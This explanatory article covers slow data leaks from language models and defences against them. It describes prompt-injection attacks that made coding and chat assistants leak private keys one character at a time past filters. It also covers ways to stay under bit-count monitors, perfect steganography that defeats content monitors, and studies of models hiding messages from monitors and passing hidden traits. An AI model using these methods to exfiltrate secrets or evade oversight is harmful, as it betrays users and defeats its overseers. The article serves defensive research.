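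They propose that providers give their ellipse to a trusted third party, who could settle disputes over whether a model produced a harmful reply. This would require log-probabilities, which providers have largely stopped returning. The restrictions that protect the last layer also make it harder for customers to check which model they are using, and for writers to test whether a model was trained on their books.

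## Credentials, hidden prompts and conversations leaked piece by piece

Extracting the last layer of a language model takes millions of queries because the layer has millions of weights. Many user and business secrets are much smaller. A few dozen requests can leak a password, an outsider can work out the gist of a chatbot's hidden instructions from its answers to four questions, and the size and timing of a single encrypted reply may reveal its topic. Defenders have far less time to notice these leaks.

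### A key sent one character at a time

AI agents often hold credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that let them use other software. They also read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers. A model receives all of this as text and can treat a stranger's words as instructions from its user. In indirect prompt injection, attackers exploit this by planting instructions in material that an agent is likely to read.

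In June 2025, a researcher found that GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, would follow instructions hidden in a comment on someone else's code. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how the assistant could then search the victim's private code for access keys and send out what it found. GitHub had rules to stop the assistant from putting stolen data into a web request. The attack avoided them by requesting a separate, permitted image for each character, so only the order of the requests carried the data. GitHub fixed the flaw by August 14 by turning off images in the chat.

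ChatGPT had a similar weakness. OpenAI had barred it from adding data to web addresses, but Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that it could still leak private data one character at a time through unaltered addresses. Radware notified OpenAI in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the problem on December 16. Both companies had applied their rules to each request separately, and every request complied.

Suppose a key has 40 characters, each chosen at random from 64 letters, digits and symbols. Each character holds 6 bits, so the key holds 240 bits, and it leaks in 40 requests if each request reveals one character. A filter that searches each request for the key, or for anything in the format of a key, misses the leak because it finds only a single character. A monitor that could count the leaked bits exactly, with a limit of 10 bits, would block the second request because it would bring the total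 to 12, leaving the attacker with 39 characters to guess.

Even a limit of 100 bits would protect this key, because the monitor would block the 17th character and leave 144 bits unknown. The attacker gains little until the key is almost complete. With four characters missing, a program could try all of the roughly 17 million possibilities if the service allowed it. Shorter secrets don't have this margin. A six-digit code holds only about 20 bits, so a limit of 10 bits would let three digits out and leave just 1,000 possibilities.

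### A running count of leaked bits

Nobody can count the leaked bits exactly in practice, because a reply containing the letter "k" leaks something only if the "k" stands for part of the key. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, built a prototype that estimates the count. After each reply, a trained scoring model compares how well the reply fits the real secret with how well it fits 16 alternatives. A reply that fits them all equally well scores about zero, and one that fits only the real secret scores at most log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. The system adds up the scores over a conversation, removes suspicious text once the total reaches 9 bits, and blocks replies at 10. This limit relies on recognising leaks as they happen, unlike a privacy budget for a database.

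The researchers tested the count on 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, with small leaks in four to eight of the turns:

| Method | Leaking conversations caught | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the credential's text | 0% | 0% |
| Search for planted decoy credentials | 6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on each turn | 12% | 4% |
| Running count with a limit of 10 bits | 90% | 0% |

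The difference is too large to be chance, but the researchers wrote the conversations themselves, and catching 45 out of 50 is consistent with a true rate from 78% to 97%. The score also tends to underestimate the true leak, so it is not an upper bound. If the scoring model detected only 0.2 of the 6 bits in each character, the whole 40-character key would add 8 bits to the count and never trigger a response.

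The conversations that escaped detection leaked early and ended before the total reached the limit. An attacker can do this deliberately, because the total resets with each conversation. Each character scores at most 4.09 bits, so two add no more than 8.2. An attacker who took two characters per conversation would have the whole key after 20 conversations without triggering the system.

A provider could prevent this by keeping one count for each credential across all conversations and accounts, but small scoring errors would also add up. If harmless replies were scored at 0.01 bits on average, 1,000 of them would use up the limit and lock out everyone who needed the agent.

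The prototype also doesn't check the data that an agent passes directly to other software through calls, although agents often use their credentials in these calls. ChatGPT opens web pages this way, so a count of leaks in its replies could have missed the attack that Radware found.

Chauhan and Revankar added a second monitor that examines the model before it writes anything. By the end of the prompt, the model has processed both the credential and the request, and its internal vectors can show whether it is about to use the credential in its answer. The monitor measures how far these vectors differ from those for harmless prompts. In a test on single messages with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it ranked an attack above a harmless prompt 99.8% of the time, compared with 73% for a search of the output. Disguising the credential in code doesn't evade this monitor, because it doesn't rely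 on the output.

Only someone with access to the model's internals can use this monitor. On a wider set of single-message attacks, the full system caught 94%, compared with 71% without the monitor. The full system also raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless prompts, which would mean 18,000 a day for a service that receives a million harmless prompts daily. The researchers describe these as controlled laboratory results, not a guarantee of performance in use.

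### Decoys and access limits

A small secret may leak completely before a statistical monitor has enough evidence to detect the leak. In the example of "however" and "but", an observer needed a score of 6.9 for an error rate of 0.1%. To reach that score within 40 requests, a monitor must gain an average of 0.17 nats from each, about 200 times as much as one output gave in that example. Forty strange web requests in a minute could easily provide this much evidence. But if the attacker spreads them among ordinary requests, so that each provides only 0.05 nats, the whole key leaks in 40 requests, well before the monitor reaches the roughly 140 it needs.

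Detection is harder when a monitor watches many accounts. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 0.1% across a million accounts, the monitor needs a score of about 20.7 for each account, which takes more than 400 such requests. Someone stealing a terabyte of weights at 6 bits per request would have to send more than a trillion requests, so even very faint evidence would add up. A 240-bit key, however, is so small that a server hiding 0.03 bits in each token could send it in 8,000 tokens, or 16 answers of 500 tokens.

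Decoy credentials avoid this delay. A decoy looks like a real key, but nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so a single attempt to log in with it is strong evidence of theft, however slowly it leaked. If an agent's context contains m real keys and k decoys, and an attacker who can't tell them apart steals one at random, Chauhan and Revankar give the chance of detection as

k/(m + k) × (1 − β),

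where β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked decoy. With one real key, nine decoys and a β of 1%, the chance is 89%.

To make convincing decoys, the researchers counted how often characters follow each other in real credentials. They added noise to these counts so that the decoys would reveal little about any one real credential. In a small test, the system detected 99% of leaked decoys, but only when it could recognise them in the model's text. In the slow conversations, the search for decoys caught only 6%, because a text filter misses a decoy sent in fragments as easily as it misses a real key.

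The login system is therefore a better place for the alarm, because the attacker must submit the whole key there. But an alarm at login comes after the leak, and in this example the attacker still has a 10% chance of picking the real key. An attacker who can see which key a tool uses can also avoid the decoys.

Keeping the real key out of the model's context is safer. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that ordinary programs confine a key to a secrets manager and a few trusted processes, whereas a key in a model's context can end up in systems designed to store and retrieve text. It proposes a vault, a separate component that holds the key and uses it on the agent's behalf. The agent can't leak a key it never receives, although an attacker who controls the agent may still misuse the actions the vault permits or leak the data those actions return.

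Short-lived keys also help. If a key expires after an hour, an attacker has to extract all 40 characters within that hour, which makes the requests easier to notice. GitHub limited access in another way by turning off images, which closed the route without anyone having to recognise an attack.

### Hidden instructions from ordinary answers

Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, hidden text that sets its role and rules. Competitors who obtain the prompt may be able to copy the product. They can try to trick the model into reciting it, but a filter can block suspicious requests and any reply that contains the prompt. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that an outsider can reconstruct much of a prompt without sending suspicious requests or receiving a reply that contains it.

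Researchers trained a small language model, called an inverter, to reconstruct a chatbot's system prompt from its answers. They had GPT-3.5 write about 25,000 system prompts based on the names and descriptions of real chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store. Under each prompt, they asked the chatbot to describe itself, suggest questions, list situations where it would be useful, and compare itself with ChatGPT. Each of these four requests asked for 16 short items, giving 64 outputs per prompt. The inverter processes each output separately, then uses all of them together to write the most likely prompt.

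A chatbot that offers to plan a vegetarian dinner probably has instructions about cooking, and another answer might reveal who its intended users are. In a related test on users' own prompts, the reconstruction improved as the number of outputs rose to 64, but increasing it to 256 made almost no difference. Collecting more answers can't reveal parts of a prompt that don't affect those answers. If a prompt tells the chatbot to change roles when someone types a certain word, the inverter will miss the second role unless someone types that word.

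The reconstructions captured the meaning of the prompts much better than the wording. When the researchers tested the inverter on new prompts written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o judged that 99% of the reconstructions would probably produce similar outputs to the originals. For 29 real prompts from the GPT Store, the figure was 66%. On a standard measure of shared words, the reconstructions scored 74% for the generated prompts and 38% for the real ones. The real prompts are a better guide to commercial products, but the sample is small and the researchers found that GPT-4o sometimes rejected nearly identical prompts.

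Later methods need fewer answers or recover more of the exact wording. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) uses five answers and no special training. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60% in one test. Its method uses the model's token probabilities, which many providers no longer return.

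In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover a prompt from only one answer. They trained an inverter to write text backwards, predicting each token from the ones that follow it. On 100 short prompts to a small Qwen model, it recovered 65% exactly, compared with 25% for the 2024 inverter and less than 1% for *Reverse Prompt Engineering*. For answers from a Llama model, it recovered only 17%. The test used users' prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens, not system prompts. Answers often repeat much of a short question, so one answer may be enough to recover it.

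A text filter can do little against this kind of reconstruction, because it would be checking four ordinary questions and 64 short statements about the product, none of which has to contain a sentence from the prompt. A log of the account's requests is hardly more useful, since many new customers ask what a chatbot can do. A strict limit on leaked information would block the product's normal answers, because a system prompt is supposed to influence them.

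Pooling is more promising against someone who wants the exact text. Kaneko and Baldwin reported that closely matching a system prompt's wording took about a thousand queries. An operator has time to notice a pattern across that many requests, but not across four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that operators shouldn't rely on a prompt's secrecy to prevent copying.

### The topic of an encrypted chat

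Encryption prevents an internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, from reading a conversation with a chatbot, but it doesn't hide how much data passes or when. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it, and the usual encryption methods add a fixed number of bytes to each message, so "hypertension" makes a longer message than "flu" if each is one token. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used message lengths in 2024 to reconstruct 27% of a chatbot's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

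*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They also sent the models roughly 11,700 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes of the encrypted messages and the time between them, keeping 20 versions for testing.

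The accuracy score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and between 71% and 84% for the Google and Amazon models.

Most people never ask a chatbot about money laundering, so the researchers also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it. They projected that an observer could catch 20% of these conversations with no false alarms for 17 models, and half of them for eight.

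These projections rest on little data. The published figures fit a test with about 2,300 unrelated conversations, where a single false alarm amounts to a rate of more than four in 10,000. With one false alarm, an observer who caught half of the target conversations would have a precision of 10.5%, the figure the researchers report for four of the models. A precision of 100% therefore means only that the classifier raised no false alarms in a small test. Microsoft's blog post, also titled *Whisper Leak* (2025), acknowledges that the volume and variety of the data limit the estimates.

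Watching the same person repeatedly could make up for this weakness. Suppose one user in 10,000 asks only about the target topic, and the classifier flags 20% of conversations about it and 0.04% of all others. One flagged conversation multiplies the odds that someone is that user by 500, but the probability is still about 5%. If the classifier also flags the person's next conversation, the probability rises to 96%. This assumes that the classifier's errors are independent, but someone who often asks about banking rules might trigger the same false alarm every time.

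McDonald and Bar Or expected repeated observation to help but didn't test it. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from AI agents in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. Their classifier identified, with 87% accuracy, which of 50 agents had produced a stretch of encrypted traffic. They then used the mix of agents in a person's history to guess which of 12 occupational groups the person belonged to. The right group was among the top three guesses for 74% of simulated users in occupations that use language models heavily, and for 69% of 49 real participants, compared with 25% for random guessing. The guesses improved as more agents appeared in a user's history.

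The provider can't detect this kind of surveillance by inspecting outputs, because the replies are harmless and the leak isn't in their text. It can't find the observer in its logs either, because the observer sends no requests. Only the observer accumulates evidence, so the provider has to weaken the signal before it leaves the server.

OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August 2025, followed by Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI, Mistral and Microsoft add text of random length to each streamed message, which hides the length of individual tokens. In a test on GPT-4o mini, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its service too small to matter in practice. Other providers declined to make changes or didn't respond.

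Random padding leaves the timing unchanged, and its effect on the total length partly averages out. If a service adds 0 to 31 characters at random to each of 400 tokens, the total padding averages 6,200 characters but typically varies by only about 185. An observer who knows the number of tokens can subtract the average and estimate the reply's length fairly well.

Sending several tokens together hides the length of each token and some of the timing. In simulations, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but lowered the score for GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake messages lowered that score by a similar amount and doubled or tripled the traffic.

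Methods that speed up a model can create further timing patterns. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a study of four such methods. An observer's accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, compared with 2% for random guessing, even with the model's usual randomness in choosing words. The study proposes and tests several defences, including padding and grouping tokens.

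Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, found that in 77% of cases, encrypted traffic from ten open models still revealed which of six kinds of task a user had requested. They ran these models themselves and repeated the same 60 prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the commercial fixes work. The test was also easier than finding one rare topic in ordinary traffic, because every conversation belonged to one of six known categories.

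A service could hide the sizes and timing almost completely by sending messages of equal size at fixed intervals, but this would use more bandwidth and slow down replies. It could also send each reply all at once, which would hide the sequence of token lengths, but without padding an observer could still see the total length.

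## Messages and traits spread thinly over many outputs

Steganography means deliberately hiding a message in content that looks ordinary, unlike the encrypted traffic that unintentionally let observers infer a chat's topic. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) describes a General Electric employee who, in July 2018, emailed himself a picture of a sunset with 40 Excel and MATLAB files hidden inside it. The picture got past the company's intrusion detection system. Someone with thousands of pictures could instead hide a little in each, and much of the theory of slow leaks comes from research on spreading data this way.

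### Measuring secrecy

In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring the secrecy of a hiding method by the relative entropy between ordinary content and content that carries a message. If C(x) is the probability that ordinary content takes the form x, and S(x) is the probability that message-bearing content does, then

D = Σ C(x) × ln(C(x)/S(x)).

The method is perfectly secure if D is zero. Otherwise, D limits how well any detector can perform. For example, a detector that never flags ordinary content must miss a hidden message with probability at least e^(−D). If D is 0.01 nats, it misses at least 99% of messages.

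For independent files, the values of D add up, so 500 files at 0.01 nats each total 5 nats. The guaranteed miss rate falls from 99% for one file to 0.7% for all 500.

### One message in many photographs

In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), Ker studied how to detect a message spread across a collection of files. Suppose a suspect's computer holds thousands of photographs, some of which may contain parts of a message. An investigator has a detector that estimates how much hidden data each photograph contains, but the estimates are noisy, so judging each photograph alone would flag many innocent ones. Ker's investigator instead pools the estimates to decide only whether the collection contains a message.

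A short calculation shows how much the suspect can hide. Suppose there are N photographs and the suspect alters a share q of them, chosen with a secret key that the receiver also has. The length of the message is proportional to N × q. Without the key, the investigator can't tell which photographs to examine, so each one is altered with probability q and ordinary otherwise. This mixture differs from ordinary content by an amount proportional to q. For small differences, relative entropy grows with the square of the difference, which is why halving the tilt towards "however" quadrupled the number of outputs needed. So

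total evidence ≈ c × N × q²,

where c depends on the hiding method. To keep the evidence below a limit L, the suspect must keep q below √(L/(c × N)). The longest safe message is then proportional to

N × √(L/(c × N)) = √(L × N/c).

Under the square-root law, the amount a suspect can safely hide grows with the square root of the number of photographs available. If a suspect with 10,000 photographs can safely fill 100 of them (1%), a suspect with a million can safely fill only 1,000 (0.1%). This assumes that every feature of the altered photographs also occurs in ordinary ones, since a single feature that never does would give the suspect away.

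Ker tested pooled detection on batches drawn from 14,000 photographs, using a simple hiding method and a well-known detector. He varied the size of the batch and the share of its total capacity that the message used. Three combinations were about equally hard to detect:

| Photographs in the batch | Share of capacity used | Total hidden, in full photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.3 |
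| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

As the law predicts, the message could grow about tenfold when the number of photographs grew a hundredfold. Pooled detection was unreliable for all three combinations, but it improved rapidly when Ker added photographs and kept the share the same.

A message is sometimes better hidden in a few outputs than spread thinly over many. If the investigator counts the photographs with a positive estimate of hidden data, a full photograph counts no more than a nearly empty one, so the suspect should fill a few completely. If the investigator averages all the estimates, the arrangement makes no difference. Against the more powerful likelihood-ratio test, thin spreading worked best only for very short messages. A defender therefore has reason to keep inspecting outputs one at a time even after adding a pooled test, because individual inspection catches heavily loaded outputs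 most easily.

Ker also found that a small bias in the detector can ruin a pooled test. The average estimate for an empty picture was off by only 0.02% of capacity on his photographs, but by 0.5% or more on some other kinds of picture, such as uncompressed colour images. A pooled test can't distinguish that error from a message that fills 0.5% of every picture, so it would flag any large collection as containing hidden messages. Pooling had the same effect on the membership tests that treated a difference in subject matter as evidence of training.

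### How well the law holds

*The square root law of steganographic capacity* first tested the law on real hiding methods in 2008. Vlasov repeated the test with newer methods on two sets of nearly 10,000 photographs each. She treated each photograph as a collection of small blocks and varied its size. A message of fixed length was harder to detect in larger photographs, while a message that grew in proportion to the photograph became easier to detect. When the message grew with the square root of the photograph's size, the detector's accuracy stayed roughly constant, although a slightly faster rate of growth fitted the results even better.

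Hiders can do better than the law by choosing their cover carefully. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025), the hider first runs a detector, then puts most of the message in images whose scores barely changed when data was hidden in them. In batches of up to 4,096 images, the safe message grew roughly as N to the power of 0.8 to 0.85 when hider and investigator used the same detector. At that rate, a hundred times as many images would hide 40 to 50 times as much, rather than the ten times expected under the law. In the worst case, a hider who relied on a poor detector and filled the images it favoured got an exponent of just 0.13, so a hundred times as many images would hide less than twice as much.

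The law's assumptions are also open to dispute. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) describes them as fairly restrictive and points to other models in which the hidden message can grow in proportion to the cover. It attributes the difference to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic. A provider can therefore use the law to estimate how an imperfect leak slows down, but not as a limit on every possible leak.

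### When there is nothing to find

The law no longer holds if the hider can reproduce the distribution of ordinary content exactly. Cachin's D is then zero for each file, so the total is zero for any number of files. A test on a million outputs would do no better than a test on one, and the hidden message could grow in proportion to the cover.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* acknowledges this exception but considers it unlikely to matter for complex digital media, such as photographs, because neither the hider nor the investigator knows their exact distribution. A language model, however, calculates the probability of every possible next token as it writes. Anyone who controls the server therefore knows the exact distribution of its ordinary output, which removes the main obstacle to perfect hiding in text.

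The match has to be exact, or very nearly so. If a hiding method left a relative entropy of one millionth of a nat per token, someone who knew what to look for could reach the score of 6.9 used earlier after about 6.9 million tokens, or roughly 14,000 answers of 500 tokens. The text carrying the message must also appear where people expect a model's output, because even a perfect imitation of a chatbot would look out of place on a forum where people write their own posts.

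Perfect secrecy in Cachin's sense applies only to tests on the content. A defender may have other information to use. For example, they can use replay verification, which reruns a prompt on a trusted server with the same random seed and compares the results.

### A preference passed on through numbers

A model's outputs can also carry a trait that nobody tried to encode. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pick up another model's preferences by training on that model's outputs, even when the outputs were unrelated to those preferences. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

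The experiment is a form of distillation, in which one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it with models whose weights are public. They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, which left 10,000 examples for each dataset. The student trained on these examples without seeing the teacher's instructions. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each.

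When the teacher model's favourite animal was the wolf, a student based on the Qwen model named wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. The training data contained no mentions of wolves, so a filter that removed such mentions could not have prevented this. Some students did more than name the animal, including one trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured cats, which replied, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

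A preference for a particular animal is harmless, and Nature Asia notes that Cloud and colleagues described the traits they chose as simplistic. But more worrying traits can pass in the same way. Hughes reports in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* that models can pick up violent tendencies from training data that never refers to violence.

The effect is most reliable when the teacher and the student come from the same base model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. The choice of student would matter much less if the number lists contained a message that any reader could understand, so the trace seems to consist mainly of associations peculiar to one model's weights. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that more recent work has shown that traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers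 requests on a broad range of subjects.

### Why the student picks it up

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, and certain other conditions hold, one very small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Real training takes many larger steps, and the result depends heavily on how the developer trains the student.

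Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. The effect was weak when this addition was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The best size also varied by trait. A love of cats transferred best with a smaller addition than a love of eagles did, and a love of dolphins didn't transfer at all. Students based on Llama 3.1 showed no effect. OpenAI's models reliably acquired traits in the original study, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies to them.

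The student's system prompt mattered just as much. One student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, chose wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt but only 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. A developer who tested the student only under Qwen's prompt would have concluded that it had not picked up the preference for wolves.

Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, found that the trait passes from teacher to student through the few tokens where a teacher with the trait and one without it would make different predictions. Hiding those tokens from the student during training removed the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the trait to a single direction in the model's internal vectors. When a teacher was pushed in this direction while generating data, the student named cats about 20 times as often as the original model did. When the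 direction was removed from the training data, the trait didn't pass. These experiments are good evidence that the cause lies in the data and isn't an accident of retraining.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA and an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Hu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it is a fragile side effect of LoRA. They strengthened the effect without LoRA, by training only the table that converts tokens into vectors, and produced it in models that had shown no sign of it under the standard method. The data already contained the trait, but the standard method had not transferred it to those models.

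### Reading the trait from the data

Hu and colleagues also explain why a large enough collection of outputs gives the teacher away. Suppose an investigator has the teacher's base model and tries out different system prompts, measuring how surprising the data is under each. On average,

surprise under a candidate prompt = a constant + relative entropy between the real prompt's outputs and the candidate's.

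The relative entropy is zero for the real prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other, so with unlimited data the real prompt would fit best. For the animal datasets, the average surprise was 0.410 with the real prompt and 0.516 with Qwen's usual one. If these figures are in nats per token, as is usual, someone who already suspected the exact prompt could reach a score of 6.9 after about 65 tokens. The trace is more than 100 times as strong as the tilt towards "however" in the first example. People miss it because they don't know which prompt to test, and there are far too many to try them all.

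The paper's method, SALVE, makes this search manageable. It first puts a block of numbers where the system prompt would go and adjusts them until the model is as likely as possible to produce the data. It then asks the model to put this block into words and builds the description one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best fit the data. In 20 runs on datasets for four animals, SALVE named the right animal 18 times. Seven common methods for finding prompts never did, and an eighth did so seven times. With so few runs, SALVE's true success rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

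SALVE also worked on data that no teacher had written. An attacker can keep only the genuine examples that a model with a certain trait would favour. Checking the examples one by one can't reveal this manipulation because each is authentic, but SALVE reliably recovered the prompt that had guided the selection. When Hu and colleagues mixed the number lists with unrelated data, SALVE identified the trait whenever the mixture still changed the student's behaviour. It was less reliable when they had given the teacher its trait by altering internal vectors instead of the prompt.

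Screening training data this way requires the weights of a suitable model, because SALVE works by adjusting that model's input. Testing the finished student is simpler but can miss the trait if the developer asks about the wrong thing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's number lists often makes a student more likely to show either the teacher's trait or a related one. A developer who checks only whether a student shares its teacher's favourite colour could therefore miss a real change.

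### Hidden plans

A model might also use its outputs to pass on a plan, perhaps to another copy of itself. Whether models can do this is a separate question from whether any has.

Researchers have been testing language models' ability to hide messages in their outputs since at least 2024, when *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* presented what it called the first complete set of steganography tests for these models. In 2025, Artur Zolkowski and colleagues found that leading models couldn't get even short messages past a monitor under ordinary conditions, but could succeed when the researchers gave them a private place to work and let them agree on a code. Models have become far more capable since then, so their failures in 2025 are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

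These tests asked models to hide information, so a success is evidence of ability, not of a tendency to do so unprompted. The teachers in the number experiments had no plan, since researchers gave them their traits and chose what they would write. None of this work documents a model spreading its own plan over its outputs in ordinary use. To establish such a case, an investigator would have to recover the plan from the outputs, or show that another model had acted on information it could have got only from those outputs. An odd pattern of words wouldn't be enough, because the number experiments show that a model can leave such patterns without any plan.

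A 100-word plan would hold only about 500 bits, at a common estimate of roughly one bit per letter for English. That is about twice the size of a strong encryption key, so the leak might finish before a defender could pool enough evidence to detect it. Replay verification wouldn't help if the model itself had composed the message, because a trusted server running the same model would produce the same text. A defender would have to examine what happens inside the model, which Cloud and colleagues also recommend as a safeguard against hidden traits.

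## Distillation campaigns against commercial models

The student models that came to prefer wolves acquired the preference through distillation, which companies normally use to pass on abilities. They have a large "teacher" model answer many questions, then train a smaller "student" to give similar answers. This gives customers who don't need the large model a cheaper option. But a competitor can also collect answers from another company's teacher. In 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models, in one case through more than 151 million prompt-and-reply exchanges.

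The secret in these cases is the model's ability, which is also what customers pay for. A provider can delete a password from a reply and leave the reply useful, but it can't remove evidence of the model's ability without making the reply worse.

### What a student gets from one answer

LawAI, a legal research group, explains that distillation traditionally meant training a student model on a teacher model's probabilities for every possible output. The term now also covers training on the teacher's text alone and using the teacher to evaluate the student's outputs.

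A teacher model's output probabilities reveal more than its text. Suppose that halfway through a proof, the teacher gives one next step a probability of 70%, another 20% and a third 10%. Someone who can see the probabilities gets all three numbers from one reply, while someone who sees only the text gets one step and would need about 400 replies to the same prompt to estimate the 20% to within about two percentage points.

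Providers have largely stopped returning detailed probabilities, but this only slows distillation. Training adjusts the student to assign higher probability to the teacher's text, which reduces the relative entropy between the two models. Learning from one proof also helps the student with similar ones, so it doesn't have to measure every probability separately.

A model's reasoning is more valuable for distillation than its answers alone, because it can run to thousands of tokens and show how to solve a hard problem whose answer may be a single number. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry safety group Frontier Model Forum, calls this reasoning a prime target.

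Even very short outputs can help train a student model. A grade from 1 to 10 holds at most 3.3 bits, but a developer can use thousands of grades to reward the student for its better attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for this purpose.

No particular number of outputs completes the leak. A student model trained on half the data is merely weaker, whereas an access key with ten characters missing is useless. The Frontier Model Forum says the result depends partly on the number of outputs and partly on the computing power available for training. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could significantly improve a student with fewer exchanges than the reported campaigns collected, so a smaller campaign could still do harm.

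### The disclosures

Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

Early in 2026, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

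In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. This was the largest campaign Anthropic had ever measured. The report covered seven companies:

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
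| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | – | no count |

The counts are minimums, and they cover periods of different lengths. Anthropic also improved its detection during the year, so the increases for Moonshot and DeepSeek may partly reflect campaigns it would have missed before.

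Also in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

### A harmless prompt, tens of thousands of times

In February, Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen repeatedly. The prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, and the reply would be ordinary analysis. Neither would contain anything a filter should block.

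But hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of this prompt tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability. Someone building a training set needs many examples of one skill, so the repetition was evidence of distillation.

Anthropic used other evidence to link the accounts and identify who was behind them. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's public product plans. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and heard from other companies that had seen the same behaviour on their platforms.

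Signals like these can be far stronger than a small change in word frequencies. If 500 supposedly unrelated customers share a few payment cards, a provider can become suspicious without thousands of outputs, but only by comparing the accounts, because each account's card looks normal on its own.

The number of requests per account is less reliable. Dividing the totals in Anthropic's September report by the number of accounts gives very different rates:

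| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, cleaning up extracted reasoning, 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests, 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

At Alibaba's peak, the average account sent a request roughly every 100 seconds, day and night, which is too often for a person typing but plausible for a company running software agents. The average Moonshot account sent fewer requests a day than many people make in a morning. A limit of 100 requests per account per day would not have stopped Moonshot or Xiaomi if they had spread their requests evenly.

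### Hiding among real customers

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies mostly used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The unrelated requests dilute the pattern, just as biasing the use of the word "however" in only some outputs does.

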